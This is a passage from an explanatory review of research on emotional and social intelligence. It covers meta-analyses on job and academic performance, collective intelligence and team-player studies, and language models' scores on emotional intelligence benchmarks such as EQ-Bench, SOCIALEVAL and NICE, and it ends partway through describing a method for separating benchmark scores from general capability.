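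Later studies found much lower correlations. Ability tests of emotional intelligence correlate about 0.24 with job performance and 0.25 with IQ. By the formula for R², adding such a test to IQ raises the explained share of the variance in job performance from 20% to just under 22%, leaving about 78% unexplained.

Goleman made stronger claims in his writing for managers. In a 1998 Harvard Business Review article, he reported that emotional intelligence was twice as important as technical skill or IQ for jobs at all levels. He based this on companies' own descriptions of the abilities that set their best employees apart. Antonakis quotes a claim from *Primal Leadership* (2002), by Goleman, Richard Boyatzis and Annie McKee, about partners at a large accounting firm. Partners who were strong in self-regulation reportedly added "a whopping 390 percent incremental profit", or $1,465,000 a year,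 while strength in analytic reasoning added only 50%. Antonakis finds it unclear what this means statistically. The comparison doesn't show whether self-regulation produced the profit, and if colleagues rated the partners' strengths, a halo effect could produce the same pattern.

Both comparisons also include only people whom employers had already selected, partly for intellectual ability. Suppose IQ correlates 0.50 with performance among all applicants, and a firm hires a group whose IQ scores vary half as much. Among those hired, the correlation falls to about 0.28, and IQ explains 8% of the variation in performance instead of 25%. IQ then looks unimportant because everyone the firm hired has a high IQ.

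In the introduction to the tenth-anniversary edition of his book, Goleman rejected the popular reading that emotional intelligence accounts for 80% of success. He wrote that the share not explained by IQ also includes family wealth, education, temperament and luck. He argued that IQ largely decides which professions people can enter, while emotional intelligence helps predict who will do best among the bright people within one. This narrower claim is more plausible, but selecting people by IQ weakens IQ as a predictor within a profession without making emotional intelligence a stronger one.

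Mayer, Salovey and Caruso distanced themselves from Goleman, writing in 2008, "Our own work never made such claims, and we actively critiqued them." But as Antonakis points out, the publisher of their test advertised that "one-quarter to nearly one-half of all job success" was due to emotional intelligence. If those figures are shares of the variation in job success, they would require correlations of about 0.50 to 0.70, two or three times what researchers have found.

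### What ability tests add at work

In an early meta-analysis of 69 studies in the Journal of Vocational Behavior, Van Rooy and Viswesvaran (2004) found that adding IQ to emotional intelligence improved the prediction of performance, but adding emotional intelligence to IQ did not. They concluded that Goleman's claim was apparently "more rhetoric than fact".

Two more meta-analyses soon followed, the first by Dana Joseph and Daniel Newman in the Journal of Applied Psychology in 2010. In *The relation between emotional intelligence and job performance*, O'Boyle, Humphrey, Pollack and colleagues (2011) sorted the measures into ability tests, questionnaires that follow the same ability model, and mixed questionnaires like Bar-On's. The corrected correlations with job performance ranged from 0.24 to 0.30. The table shows how much of the variation in job performance the measures explained beyond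 IQ and the Big Five, as reported in a research summary by Joseph and Newman (2015).

| Measure | Joseph and Newman, 2010 | O'Boyle and colleagues, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability tests | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Ability tests, emotionally demanding jobs only | 1.5% | – |
| Mixed questionnaires | 14.2% | 6.8% |

If IQ and personality together correlate 0.50 with job performance, explaining another 0.2% of the variance raises that correlation to 0.502. Joseph and Newman write that emotional intelligence measured as an ability does "almost nothing" to predict overall job performance once IQ and personality are in the model.

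O'Boyle's university announced the second meta-analysis very differently. Virginia Commonwealth University's *Study* calls emotional intelligence a "strong predictor" of job performance and says that the work helps to settle the debate. O'Boyle and colleagues found that all three kinds of measure had substantial relative importance, but they used dominance analysis, which averages what a predictor explains on its own with what it adds to the others. The predictor therefore gets some credit for variation that IQ would have explained anyway. With the correlations used above and a correlation of 0.47 between IQ and performance, an ability test explains 5.8% of the variation in performance on its own and 1.6% beyond what IQ explains. Dominance analysis would credit it with the average, 3.7%.

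Joseph and Newman also proposed a cascading model of how emotional skills affect job performance. In the model, people have to perceive an emotion before they can understand it, and understand it before they can regulate it. Regulation then affects performance. A hotel clerk might notice that a guest is speaking sharply, realize that the guest is embarrassed about a declined card, and stay calm instead of answering in the same tone. Joseph and Newman link perceiving to conscientiousness, understanding to cognitive ability, and regulating to emotional stability.

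If the model is right, the early steps can predict performance only weakly. Suppose each skill correlates 0.5 with the next, and regulating emotions correlates 0.22 with performance. The correlation between perceiving emotions and performance would then be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.22, or about 0.06, unless perceiving emotions also helps in some other way. Joseph and Newman found that the model fitted their combined data. But this is weak evidence for the order of the steps, because a chain running in the opposite direction would imply the same correlations. For example, staying calm may help people notice what others feel.

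Joseph and Newman found a correlation of 0.22 between managing emotions and performance in jobs with a lot of emotional labor, and 0.01 in other jobs, according to Kluemper, DeGroot and Choi's *Emotion Management Ability* (2011). The sociologist Arlie Hochschild coined the term "emotional labor" for managing one's feelings to produce the display that a job requires. Joseph and Newman split the jobs only after finding a negligible overall effect, and their samples of emotionally demanding jobs were small.

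For ability tests as a whole, Joseph and Newman even found a negative relationship with performance in jobs with little emotional labor. This may be due to chance, but Antonakis offers a possible explanation, the "curse of emotion". A manager who is very sensitive to other people's feelings may put off a decision that the organization needs but that hurts someone.

Kluemper and colleagues tried to replicate the result in two studies of people in emotionally demanding jobs. The ability to manage emotions predicted performance beyond IQ and the Big Five in both studies, and it was the strongest single predictor. It also helped predict how much people assisted their colleagues and how often they behaved badly toward them. This is the best evidence for ability measures at work. However, people who already hold a job usually vary less in IQ than applicants do, which gives other predictors an advantage.

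Kluemper and colleagues also cite a 2010 review by Peter Harms and Marcus Credé, who found only six articles that allowed a comparison with both IQ and the Big Five. Emotional intelligence did not add significantly to the prediction of academic or work performance in any of them. Small studies can easily miss small gains, though, so this result is not decisive. If the other predictors explain about 25% of the variation, a study needs roughly 400 people for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1.5 percentage points, and roughly 2,900 for a gain of 0.2 points. In 2015 the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test cost researchers $6 per person, according to Antonakis, so testing 2,900 people would have cost over $17,000.

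### How well IQ predicts job performance

The gain from an emotional intelligence test also depends on how well IQ predicts performance, and researchers disagree about that. They usually raise the observed correlation to allow for random errors in supervisors' ratings and for the narrow range of IQ among employees. The correction for rating errors increases every predictor's correlation by the same factor, so it doesn't change which predictor is best. The correction for range probably raises IQ's correlation most, because employers select people for intellectual ability more often than for emotional skill.

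Joseph and Newman assumed that IQ correlates 0.47 with job performance. Antonakis objects that this favored emotional intelligence, and prefers a value of about 0.70 from a 2008 study by Frank Schmidt and colleagues. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that the usual corrections for range restriction were too large, and lowered the estimate to 0.31. The table below uses the formula for R² to show how much an ability test of emotional intelligence would add to IQ in predicting performance under each assumption, if the test correlates 0.24 with performance and 0.25 with IQ.

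| Assumed correlation between IQ and job performance | Variation explained by IQ | Variation added by the ability test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| 0.47 | 22.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 49.0% | 0.5% |

These gains are larger than those in the meta-analyses partly because the calculation leaves out personality. The choice of assumption changes the gain about sixfold, so a published figure such as 0.2% is less precise than it looks. But no assumption in this range supports Goleman's subtitle. Even in the first row, IQ explains over three times as much as the test adds, and more than the 5.8% the test explains alone.

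Antonakis exaggerates in the other direction. He writes that a correlation of 0.70 means 85% of people with above-median intelligence will also perform above the median at work. This figure comes from a shortcut that treats people as either high or low on each measure. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the correct figure is about 75%.

### Why questionnaires predict job performance

The mixed questionnaires are harder to dismiss, because they added 14% in one meta-analysis and 7% in the other. The results probably differ because the two teams started from different correlations. Joseph and Newman estimated that mixed questionnaires correlate 0.47 with job performance, the same value they used for IQ, while O'Boyle and colleagues found no more than 0.30.

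In *Why does self-reported emotional intelligence predict job performance?*, Joseph, Jin, Newman and O'Boyle (2015) point out that earlier estimates relied on few studies and that nobody was sure what the self-report questionnaires measured. They suspected that developers of these questionnaires took statements from many well-known areas of psychology and put them together under a new name, a process they call heterogeneous domain sampling.

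A score made in this way can predict well without measuring anything new. If five traits are unrelated to one another and each correlates only 0.13 with job performance, their average will correlate 0.13 × √5, or 0.29, with performance, so it will look like a better predictor than any one of them. If a researcher then controls for all five traits, the average will not improve the prediction.

The results of the 2015 meta-analysis are very close to this example. Seven known characteristics together correlated 0.79 with the mixed questionnaires and so accounted for 62% of the variation in their scores:

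- conscientiousness
- extraversion
- emotional stability
- general mental ability
- ability emotional intelligence
- self-efficacy, which is confidence in one's own competence
- people's ratings of their own job performance

The updated correlation between the questionnaires and supervisors' ratings of job performance was 0.29. Controlling for the seven characteristics reduced the questionnaires' weight in the prediction from 0.29 to −0.02. The two earlier meta-analyses had controlled for IQ and the Big Five but not for self-efficacy or self-rated performance, so their estimates of the questionnaires' weight included the effects of both.

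The result doesn't show that emotional skill is useless, because the controls include ability emotional intelligence. But ability tests add so little on their own that they can't explain much of the original 7% or 14%. The argument van der Linden and colleagues made about personality also applies here, because controlling for everything a questionnaire consists of will always leave it with nothing to add. Joseph and Newman concede that the mixed questionnaires may still be useful in practice, but a mixture of known traits is not evidence for a separate emotional ability.

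The 2015 study also helps with the problem of self-flattery, which arises again when employees rate both their emotional skill and their own performance. If self-flattery loads 0.5 on each measure, it adds 0.25 to the correlation between them, so a real correlation of 0.20 could appear as 0.45. Supervisors' ratings avoid this bias, although a supervisor may also be too generous to a confident employee.

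The self-rating problem matters for interpreting a later meta-analysis. *Emotional intelligence and job performance* (Grobelny et al., 2021) combined 99 samples with 17,889 people and estimated a correlation of 0.45 between emotional intelligence and job performance. It concluded that the results support both ability and trait emotional intelligence. Self-report measures had the strongest relation to performance and ability tests the weakest, and the size of the correlation depended on how the studies had measured performance. One would expect this pattern if part of the correlation comes from self-flattery. The 0.45 figure also doesn't measure how much emotional intelligence adds to IQ and personality in predicting performance, so it doesn't contradict the 2015 result.

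Supporters of ability tests sometimes overstate what the same research shows. Mayer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that emotional intelligence predicts outcomes such as job performance beyond the other broad intelligences, and listed the 2015 study among their evidence. But that study's main finding was about questionnaires, which the developers of the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test don't regard as measures of intelligence. The 2025 claim is also narrower than it sounds, because it doesn't address whether emotional intelligence predicts these outcomes beyond personality.

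### School grades

The case for emotional intelligence is somewhat better at school. Carolyn MacCann, who led the 2014 study of emotional intelligence as a broad ability, also led the largest meta-analysis on academic performance, *Emotional intelligence predicts academic performance* (2020). It combined 1,246 correlations from 158 publications, covering 42,529 students. The overall correlation was 0.20, but it varied with the kind of measure. The last column shows how much of the variation in performance each kind explained beyond IQ and the Big Five.

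| Measure | Correlation with academic performance | Variation added |
|---|---|---|
| Ability tests | 0.24 | 1.7% |
| Self-ratings of emotional skill | 0.12 | 0.7% |
| Mixed questionnaires | 0.19 | 2.3% |

Ability tests had the highest correlation with academic performance, whereas self-reports had the highest with job performance. Shared methods may explain part of this difference. School exams and ability tests both consist of questions with right answers, often answered in writing, while self-reports and performance ratings both record someone's opinion of an employee. Mixed questionnaires still added slightly more than ability tests did, possibly because they measure traits beyond the Big Five, such as self-efficacy.

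Understanding emotions added 3.9% and managing them 3.6%, each about twice as much as the total score of the ability tests. The total score also includes perceiving emotions and using them in thinking, which evidently have less to do with grades. The 3.9% gain is the largest for any ability measure in these meta-analyses, and could be useful to a school trying to identify students who need help.

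In the University of Sydney's *Students with high emotional intelligence get better grades* (2020), MacCann says that intelligence and a conscientious personality are the most important traits for academic success, and that emotional intelligence is "a third factor". The evidence supports this claim, which is more modest than Goleman's. But the ranking doesn't show how large the gaps are, and on these figures emotional intelligence is far behind intelligence.

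It is also unclear why emotional intelligence helps with grades. MacCann and colleagues suggest three reasons: students who regulate their emotions cope better with anxiety and boredom, students with social skills get on better with teachers and classmates, and some school subjects teach the same things that the tests measure. The third reason fits their finding that ability tests of emotional intelligence predicted performance better in the humanities than in science. Explaining why a character in a novel feels ashamed takes the same vocabulary and knowledge as doing well on a test of emotional understanding. If the IQ tests in these studies measured verbal knowledge poorly, some of the 3.9% may be verbal ability that they missed.

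## Social skill measured by behaviour and team results

The tests that researchers have compared with grades and job performance ask people to solve problems about emotions or to describe themselves. Neither kind shows how people behave with others in person. Other researchers have tried to measure this directly, by rating people's behaviour or by checking whether teams do better when a particular person joins them.

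### What people can do and what they usually do

Lee Cronbach called social intelligence undefined and unmeasured. In the same textbook, he distinguished tests of maximal performance, such as IQ tests, from tests of typical performance, such as personality questionnaires.

In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli showed that people's best performance can be a poor guide to their usual performance, even in simple work. They asked supermarket cashiers to ring up a set of groceries as quickly and accurately as they could. The results were only loosely related to the cashiers' records from ordinary shifts.

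They argued that people perform at their maximum when they know someone is evaluating them, accept that they should do their best, and need to keep it up only briefly. Nearly everyone tries hard under these conditions, so the remaining differences mostly reflect ability. On an ordinary day, some people try harder than others, so motivation matters more.

In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson tested this explanation with 138 people who searched for information on the internet. Participants tried harder when they knew it was time to do their best, and their performance then depended more on knowledge and skill and less on motivation. Later research also found that ability is more closely related to maximal than to typical performance.

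### Should-do and would-do questions

The same distinction affects written tests of social skill. Suppose a colleague takes credit for your work in a meeting. The question can be what you should do, which measures whether you know the best response, or what you would do, which is closer to your typical behavior. Someone who knows that a calm private conversation works best may still expect to lose their temper.

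Harald Freudenthaler and Aljoscha Neubauer compared asking people for the best way to manage emotions with asking how they usually respond. Answers about the best response were related to intelligence, while answers about their usual response were related mainly to personality. Tests described earlier fit this pattern. MacCann and Roberts's management test, which asks for the best response, overlaps with verbal reasoning. The Geneva test's section on regulating one's own emotions, which asks what people would do, is related to neuroticism but not to fluid reasoning.

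A separate social ability is hard to find by rewording a test's questions, because asking what people should do makes the test more like an IQ test, and asking what they would do makes it more like a personality questionnaire. Answers about what people would do are also only their predictions about themselves, and job applicants have an incentive to say what they should do instead.

### Rating what people do

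Weis and Süß found only two definitions of social intelligence that cover both understanding people and behaving well toward them: Edward Thorndike's, and one from 1933 by Philip Vernon, who included the ability to "get along with others". Role plays and rated interviews test the behavior, but as in the cashiers' speed test, people know they are being judged. They also need to be charming for only a few minutes, so the results may not be a good guide to how they treat colleagues over a year.

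Judges also have no agreed standard for success. Wild, Cutler and Bachorowski (2023) point out in *Quantifying social performance* that a conversation, unlike an arithmetic problem, is seldom simply correct or incorrect. Trying harder does not always help either, since people who pay close attention to their own behavior can become awkward. Wild and colleagues suggest that the depth of someone's best friendship might show maximal social performance, and that acquaintances' ratings of that person's friendliness might show typical performance.

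Wild and colleagues propose treating social performance as a form of expertise, like skill at chess. In their view, people draw on intelligence, personality and specific skills, but become good at dealing with others through experience, which makes their reactions faster and more automatic. Memories of each conversation help them predict how the next one will go.

Scores on emotional intelligence tests tend to rise with age, which fits the view that social skill is a form of expertise gained through practice. But vocabulary also grows with age, so this evidence doesn't distinguish social expertise from ordinary acquired knowledge. Proponents also point out that emotional intelligence scores, unlike IQ scores, have not risen from one generation to the next. This suggests that the two kinds of test respond to different influences, though it doesn't show that practice is one of them.

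The expertise view explains why different measures of social skill might agree only weakly, since a good negotiator may have had little practice at comforting a friend. Wild and colleagues leave open how far social expertise transfers from one setting to another. If it transfers poorly, there may be no general social ability to measure.

The social expertise measure is so far a self-report questionnaire of 25 statements about people's typical behavior. Observers who did not know the participants rated high scorers' interactions as better, and most self-ratings lack this kind of evidence. Confidence could explain the link, though, since confident people may rate themselves highly and observers may like them.

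### Woolley's group factor

Researchers can score how well a team solves puzzles without asking anyone's opinion. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) applied Spearman's approach to teams by testing whether groups that do well on one task tend to do well on others, as individuals do.

In the first study by Woolley and colleagues, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as brainstorming, visual puzzles, moral judgments and planning a shopping trip. Groups' scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.28. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation and the next for only 18%, which is similar to the pattern in individual intelligence tests. The researchers called the first factor collective intelligence, or c. It correlated 0.52 with how well the groups then played checkers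 against a computer. A second study of 152 groups, with two to five members each, gave similar results.

The combined data showed how the group factor related to the members:

| Characteristic of the group | Correlation with the group factor |
|---|---|
| Average IQ of members | 0.15 |
| Highest IQ in the group | 0.19 |
| Average score on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test | 0.26 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
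| Unevenness of speaking turns | −0.41 |

Groups did worse when a few people did most of the talking. The proportion of women seemed to matter mainly because women scored higher on the Eyes Test.

These results are weak evidence that social sensitivity matters more to a group than its members' intelligence. With at most 192 groups, each correlation has a margin of error of at least 0.14 either way, so 0.26 and 0.15 could easily come from equally strong relationships. The figure for speaking turns came from only some of the groups, and its cause is unclear because a group that is doing badly may fall silent and leave one person to talk.

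### The reanalyses

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reexamined six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. For example, in the first study from the 2010 data, the factor correlated 0.86 with the groups' matrix reasoning and 0.80 with their typing, but 0.42 with moral reasoning and 0.38 with brainstorming. It therefore shared 74% of its variation with matrix reasoning, a standard kind of IQ question, and 14% with brainstorming.

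Crede and Howardson also thought that two artifacts might have inflated the correlations between tasks. If a few groups made little effort throughout, they would do badly on everything, which alone would make the scores correlate. Members' individual abilities would also make the scores correlate, since a group that happens to get three clever people will do better at most things. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support this interpretation, but agreed that the measures needed improvement.

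Bates and Gupta (2016) made a more direct challenge in *Smart groups of smart people*, arguing that IQ is the origin of collective intelligence. In their studies, members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, whereas Woolley's correlation of 0.15 implies about 2%. A gap this large probably comes more from the tasks and methods than from the people in the groups.

Other researchers have had trouble finding the factor. LSE Business Review's *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017) describes a study that used brainstorming, a group decision, a negotiation and a task combining all three. The researchers first checked with 91 people that individual intelligence mattered for these tasks, but their online groups showed no general factor.

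*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined the available studies and found that the group factor correlated 0.26 with performance on other group tasks. Only five of the samples measured members' intelligence, so it is unclear how much of this correlation was independent of IQ. Seven of the 19 samples came from researchers independent of Woolley and her co-authors. Every attempt by Woolley's network reproduced the factor, but every independent attempt failed at least in part.

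The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and supports the collective intelligence factor. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that all 22 studies came from Woolley's own research program and used its online tests. In their own study, two factors resembling fluid ability and acquired knowledge explained the scores better than one did, but 29 groups are too few to settle the question.

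Rowe and colleagues also cite a review that found a single factor only in well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles. It found several factors in tasks that involved planning, conflict or mixed motives. Social skill should matter most in these tasks, so a general group factor may be a poor measure of it.

*The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), a paper from Woolley's own network, reports that a hierarchy with collective memory, attention and reasoning below the general factor fits the data better than the alternatives tried.

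Even if the collective intelligence factor is real, it describes a group rather than its individual members. Woolley and colleagues assembled each group only once, so they could not tell whether a good result came from one member or from a lucky combination of members.

### Estimating one person's contribution

In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) moved people between teams to find those who consistently make their teams do better than the members' own skills would predict. A chess grandmaster improves any chess team, but counts as a team player in this sense only if the team gains something beyond the grandmaster's own chess skill.

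They used three tasks that people can do alone or together. In one, people memorized words, images and stories. In another, they looked for the highest value of an unknown mathematical function by trying different inputs. The third consisted of pattern puzzles from tests of fluid reasoning. The estimate has five steps:

1. Everyone does the tasks alone.
2. The researchers assign people at random to teams of three. Each person works in four different teams, and each team gets one member from the top, middle and bottom third of the solo scores.
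3. A regression across all teams estimates how much the members' solo scores on a task contribute to the team's score, and so predicts a score for each team.
4. The researchers subtract the predicted score from the actual one and average this difference over the three tasks.
5. Each person's team player index is the average difference across the teams they worked in.

Suppose the regression shows that a team's predicted score is 12 points plus 0.8 times its members' average solo score. Ana's four teams then might look like this:

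| Ana's team | Average solo score | Predicted team score | Actual team score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Ben and Carla | 60 | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| With Dan and Eva | 50 | 52 | 55 | +3 |
| With Fay and Gus | 55 | 56 | 55 | −1 |
| With Hal and Ida | 65 | 64 | 68 | +4 |

Ana's index is 12 divided by 4, or +3. Ben was also on her best team, which scored +6, and nobody could tell from that result alone which of them contributed more. If Ben's other three teams scored −4, −3 and +1, his index is 0, which suggests that Ana contributed more to the +6.

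Four teams are still too few to judge Ana reliably. Suppose luck, including who her teammates are, gives each team's difference a standard deviation of 6 points. Averaging over four teams halves this to 3, so Ana's +3 could easily be chance. The researchers can estimate more reliably how much people differ in general. If everyone's indices have a standard deviation of 3.5, their variance is 12.25. Luck accounts for 9 of that, leaving 3.25, so the real differences between people have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points.

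Weidmann and Deming used a statistical model to make this kind of separation. In 343 teams made up from 255 people, they estimated that someone one standard deviation better as a team player raises a team's score by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% of the effect of a member's skill at the task. To check whether luck alone could explain the result, they simulated 5,000 random allocations of people to teams. The real estimate exceeded more than 97% of the simulated ones.

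### How the index relates to IQ and social sensitivity

The team player index correlated 0.05 with IQ and had no significant relation to age, gender, education or the three personality traits measured, but it correlated 0.16 with the Eyes Test. Weidmann and Deming concluded that being a good team player is distinct from general ability.

The method largely guarantees the low correlation with IQ, so that correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The IQ measure was the solo version of the pattern puzzles, and the calculation removes the effect of solo puzzle scores before estimating the index. Without any correction for solo skills, a person's effect on their teams correlated 0.37 with IQ and 0.30 with the Eyes Test. After the correction, people still differed in their effect on teams, and a social test helped predict those differences, which is more informative than the low correlation.

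Westfall and Yarkoni's warning applies here too. If the solo tests measure skill imperfectly, some of the skill they miss will end up in the index and look like teamwork. The tests' average reliability was only 0.63. When Weidmann and Deming controlled for all three solo skills at once, the effect fell from 0.13 to 0.11 and was only marginally significant. When they also adjusted for the tests' unreliability, it rose to 0.16. This is reassuring, but the adjustment depends on the reliability estimate being right.

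They also tested the index on a new task, in which 85 teams had to work out which digit each of ten letters stood for. Teams with a higher average index did better, but the result was not statistically significant. A measure of social skill that combined the index and the Eyes Test predicted the teams' scores about as well as average IQ did.

Their claim that social skill improves team performance about as much as IQ is based on that comparison, which is fragile. Social skill explained 4.6% of the variation, IQ explained 4.7%, and the two together explained 7.4%, so social skill added 2.7 percentage points to what IQ explained alone. That would be a larger gain than most ability tests of emotional intelligence achieve, but with 85 teams it could be due to chance.

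### What team players do

Weidmann and Deming found some evidence that team players make others try harder. Only 5% of teams with a strong team player rushed through the pattern puzzles, compared with 13% of other teams. In the memory task, most teams had each member memorize different material, so teammates could not help each other with the answers. Members still remembered more when their teammates scored high on the Eyes Test.

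Socially skilled teams showed no sign of dividing the work better. Their advantage may therefore come from getting teammates to perform closer to their maximum than they typically do. It may also depend on participants being paid a fixed amount whatever their results, since a team working for a large bonus might try hard without any encouragement.

If so, effort is not simply the artifact that Crede and Howardson suspected in the group factor. A person who reliably gets others to make an effort has a useful social skill, although it is not obviously a form of intelligence. The skill could come from warmth or enthusiasm as much as from understanding people, and the study measured personality only with short scales.

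### The objections it answers and what it costs

The design avoids several problems that undermined the paper tests. The puzzles have right answers, so researchers don't need a consensus or expert key to decide what counts as socially intelligent. Participants don't rate each other, which rules out a halo effect. Reading skill and practice with tests also raise the solo scores, so the prediction already accounts for most of their effect. A patient like EVR, who knew what to do but could not do it, would get no credit for knowing unless his teams did better than predicted.

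Weidmann and Deming's index doesn't solve the problem of convergent validity. Earlier measures of social skill hardly agreed with one another, and the index's only link to another social measure is a correlation of 0.16 with a test whose own validity is in dispute. Noise in the index lowers this correlation, but we can't tell by how much without better measurements. Weidmann and Deming also studied strangers who briefly solved simple problems together, so their results may not apply to colleagues who have to settle a conflict or work together for years.

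Better measurements would be expensive. Weidmann and Deming tested 434 people individually, but only 274 came to both laboratory sessions, and the data were usable for 255. They paid $100 to each person who finished, more than $27,000 in all, and still could not measure individuals precisely. Halving the luck in Ana's score would take 16 teams instead of four. An employer could give applicants the Eyes Test in a few minutes, but its scores share only about 2% of their variation with the index.

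## Language models taking social and emotional intelligence tests

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. It can finish a written test in minutes, and testing it is much cheaper than testing people in teams. Researchers have given language models emotional intelligence tests that psychologists wrote for people, and benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions written for models.

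Language models often do well on these tests. But larger and newer models do better on almost every written test, so a high social score may only reflect general capability, the common factor behind a model's scores on many unrelated benchmarks. Critics of the George Washington test similarly objected that its scores might only reflect general intelligence (g).

### Tests written for people

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six language models averaged 81% correct on five standard tests, compared with 56% for people. The models were ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Copilot 365.

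The researchers also had ChatGPT write new versions of the tests, which more than 400 people took. AlphaGalileo's press release *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?* quotes Schlegel calling these "as reliable, clear and realistic as the original tests". But in the article itself, Schlegel and colleagues report that the two sets were not statistically equivalent in clarity, realism, internal consistency or correlation with a vocabulary test, although all the differences were small. People's scores on the two sets correlated 0.46. Unless the tests are quite unreliable, that is too low for the new versions to replace the old ones.

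Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge about emotions and how to regulate them. The average scores support that, but they don't show whether emotional intelligence is separate from general intelligence. Testing that requires correlations between scores on emotional tests and scores on other tests. Models that beat people on emotional tests might beat them by as much on vocabulary tests, and six models are too few to show whether the models that do best on emotional tests also do best on everything else.

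### EQ-Bench and its correlation with exam questions

*EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) compares language models' scores on emotional and general intelligence. In each of its 60 questions, the model being tested reads a tense dialogue written by GPT-4 and rates how strongly a character feels each of four emotions. In one dialogue, an art critic named Brandon defends his harsh reviews. Paech's reference answer is 1 for offended, 0 for empathetic, 4 for confident and 5 for dismissive.

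If a model answers 6, 0, 7 and 7, the scoring program rescales these ratings to 3, 0, 3.5 and 3.5 so that they add up to 10. The rescaled ratings differ from the reference answers by 2, 0, 0.5 and 1.5, or 4 in total, so the model scores 10 − 4 = 6. Random answers score about zero on average. Paech chose the reference answers without outside experts and acknowledges that such questions have no objectively correct answer.

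EQ-Bench scores correlated 0.97 with MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 questions on many academic subjects. They also correlated 0.94 with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. Yet they correlated only weakly with SECEU, another test of emotional understanding with a similar question format. From the published scores of nine models, that correlation works out at between 0.2 and 0.3. (The paper gives two different EQ-Bench scores for five of the nine, but the correlation falls in this range with either set.)

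By Campbell and Fiske's standards, this is a worse result than the George Washington test's. EQ-Bench agrees almost perfectly with exam questions and hardly at all with another emotional test, so it has neither discriminant nor convergent validity. Paech blames SECEU for the disagreement, with some reason, since SECEU takes the average human answer as correct and yet placed Curie, an early and weak OpenAI model, above the human average. But Paech also counts the 0.97 correlation with exam questions as a success, because EQ-Bench was meant to be a proxy for broad intelligence, and a test built for that purpose can't also be evidence of a separate ability.

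### Newer benchmarks

Later benchmarks cover more of what people mean by social skill. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote the 400 questions in *EmoBench* by hand to test understanding emotions and applying that understanding. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) describes how EQ-Bench 3 replaced the rating questions with role-played conversations, such as one about mediating a dispute at work.

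Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to test understanding and action together in *SOCIALEVAL*. They hired screenwriters to write 153 branching stories in Chinese and translated them into English. In one task, the model plays the protagonist and chooses between lines of dialogue at each turning point, and only some endings achieve the protagonist's goal. A second task has 2,493 multiple-choice questions about which line shows a particular ability. The researchers tested 19 models and 20 graduate students.

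| Task | People, average (Chinese / English) | Best model (Chinese / English) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the protagonist's goal | 62% / 55% | 47% / 46% |
| Recognizing the ability | 80% / 79% | 78% / 75% |

Models fell furthest behind people in stories that called for manipulation or open conflict. On the Chinese version, DeepSeek-R1 reached the goal in 28% of these stories, while people reached it in 51%. The models tended to choose friendly lines even when these made the protagonist fail. This looks more like a habit than a lack of understanding and resembles the difference between typical and maximal performance in people.

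The overall scores still seem to reflect general capability. Among the open Qwen 2.5 models, success at reaching the goal on the Chinese version rose with each increase in model size, from 34% to 40%. The 19 models also rank similarly on the two tasks, with a correlation of about 0.95 between the rankings. Knowing what to do and choosing it therefore go together in these models, unlike in EVR, the patient with frontal damage. Some of the agreement may arise because both tasks are multiple-choice and use the same stories.

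Chen and colleagues also looked for separate abilities inside two versions of Llama 3.1. Internal activity for five groups of abilities formed more distinct clusters in the larger version, and the researchers compare these clusters to specialized regions of the brain. The caution about brain injuries applies here too, because separate parts can still produce scores that rise and fall together. The clusters may also partly reflect wording, since the researchers fed in each question with its answer, and the questions followed the definitions of the abilities.

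The newest models in these studies took NICE, a Chinese benchmark that Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built with the help of 23 experts. It divides social intelligence into four categories (cognition, interaction, experience and norms) and 11 dimensions. For each of 137 situations, the model ranks three responses from best to worst and gets credit only if the whole order is right. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus averaged 75%, compared with 70% for 14 Chinese-speaking adults.

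People clearly did better than the models only on communication, scoring 52% against 43%. Gemini and GPT-5.5 had the highest overall scores and the lowest communication scores, while Claude Opus 4.7 came last overall and first on communication. Qi and colleagues infer that communication is a relatively independent skill that growth in general capability may not improve.

The evidence for this is thin. Communication has 12 questions, and the best and worst models differ by fewer than two of them. With five models and 11 dimensions, the order of the models on one dimension may differ from their order on the total score by chance. Qi and colleagues answer that the models gave consistent results when the test was repeated, but this only shows that a model tends to get the same questions wrong each time, not that the models would rank in the same order on 12 different questions.

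### Ren and colleagues' method

To find out whether a benchmark measures something separate, researchers need many models and a good measure of general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, worked out a method for benchmarks of AI safety. Their title refers to presenting a general improvement in a model as progress on safety. The method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on general benchmarks in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
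2. Rescale every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominates because of its units.
3. Find the first principal component, the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. A model's value on this sum is its capabilities score. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table.
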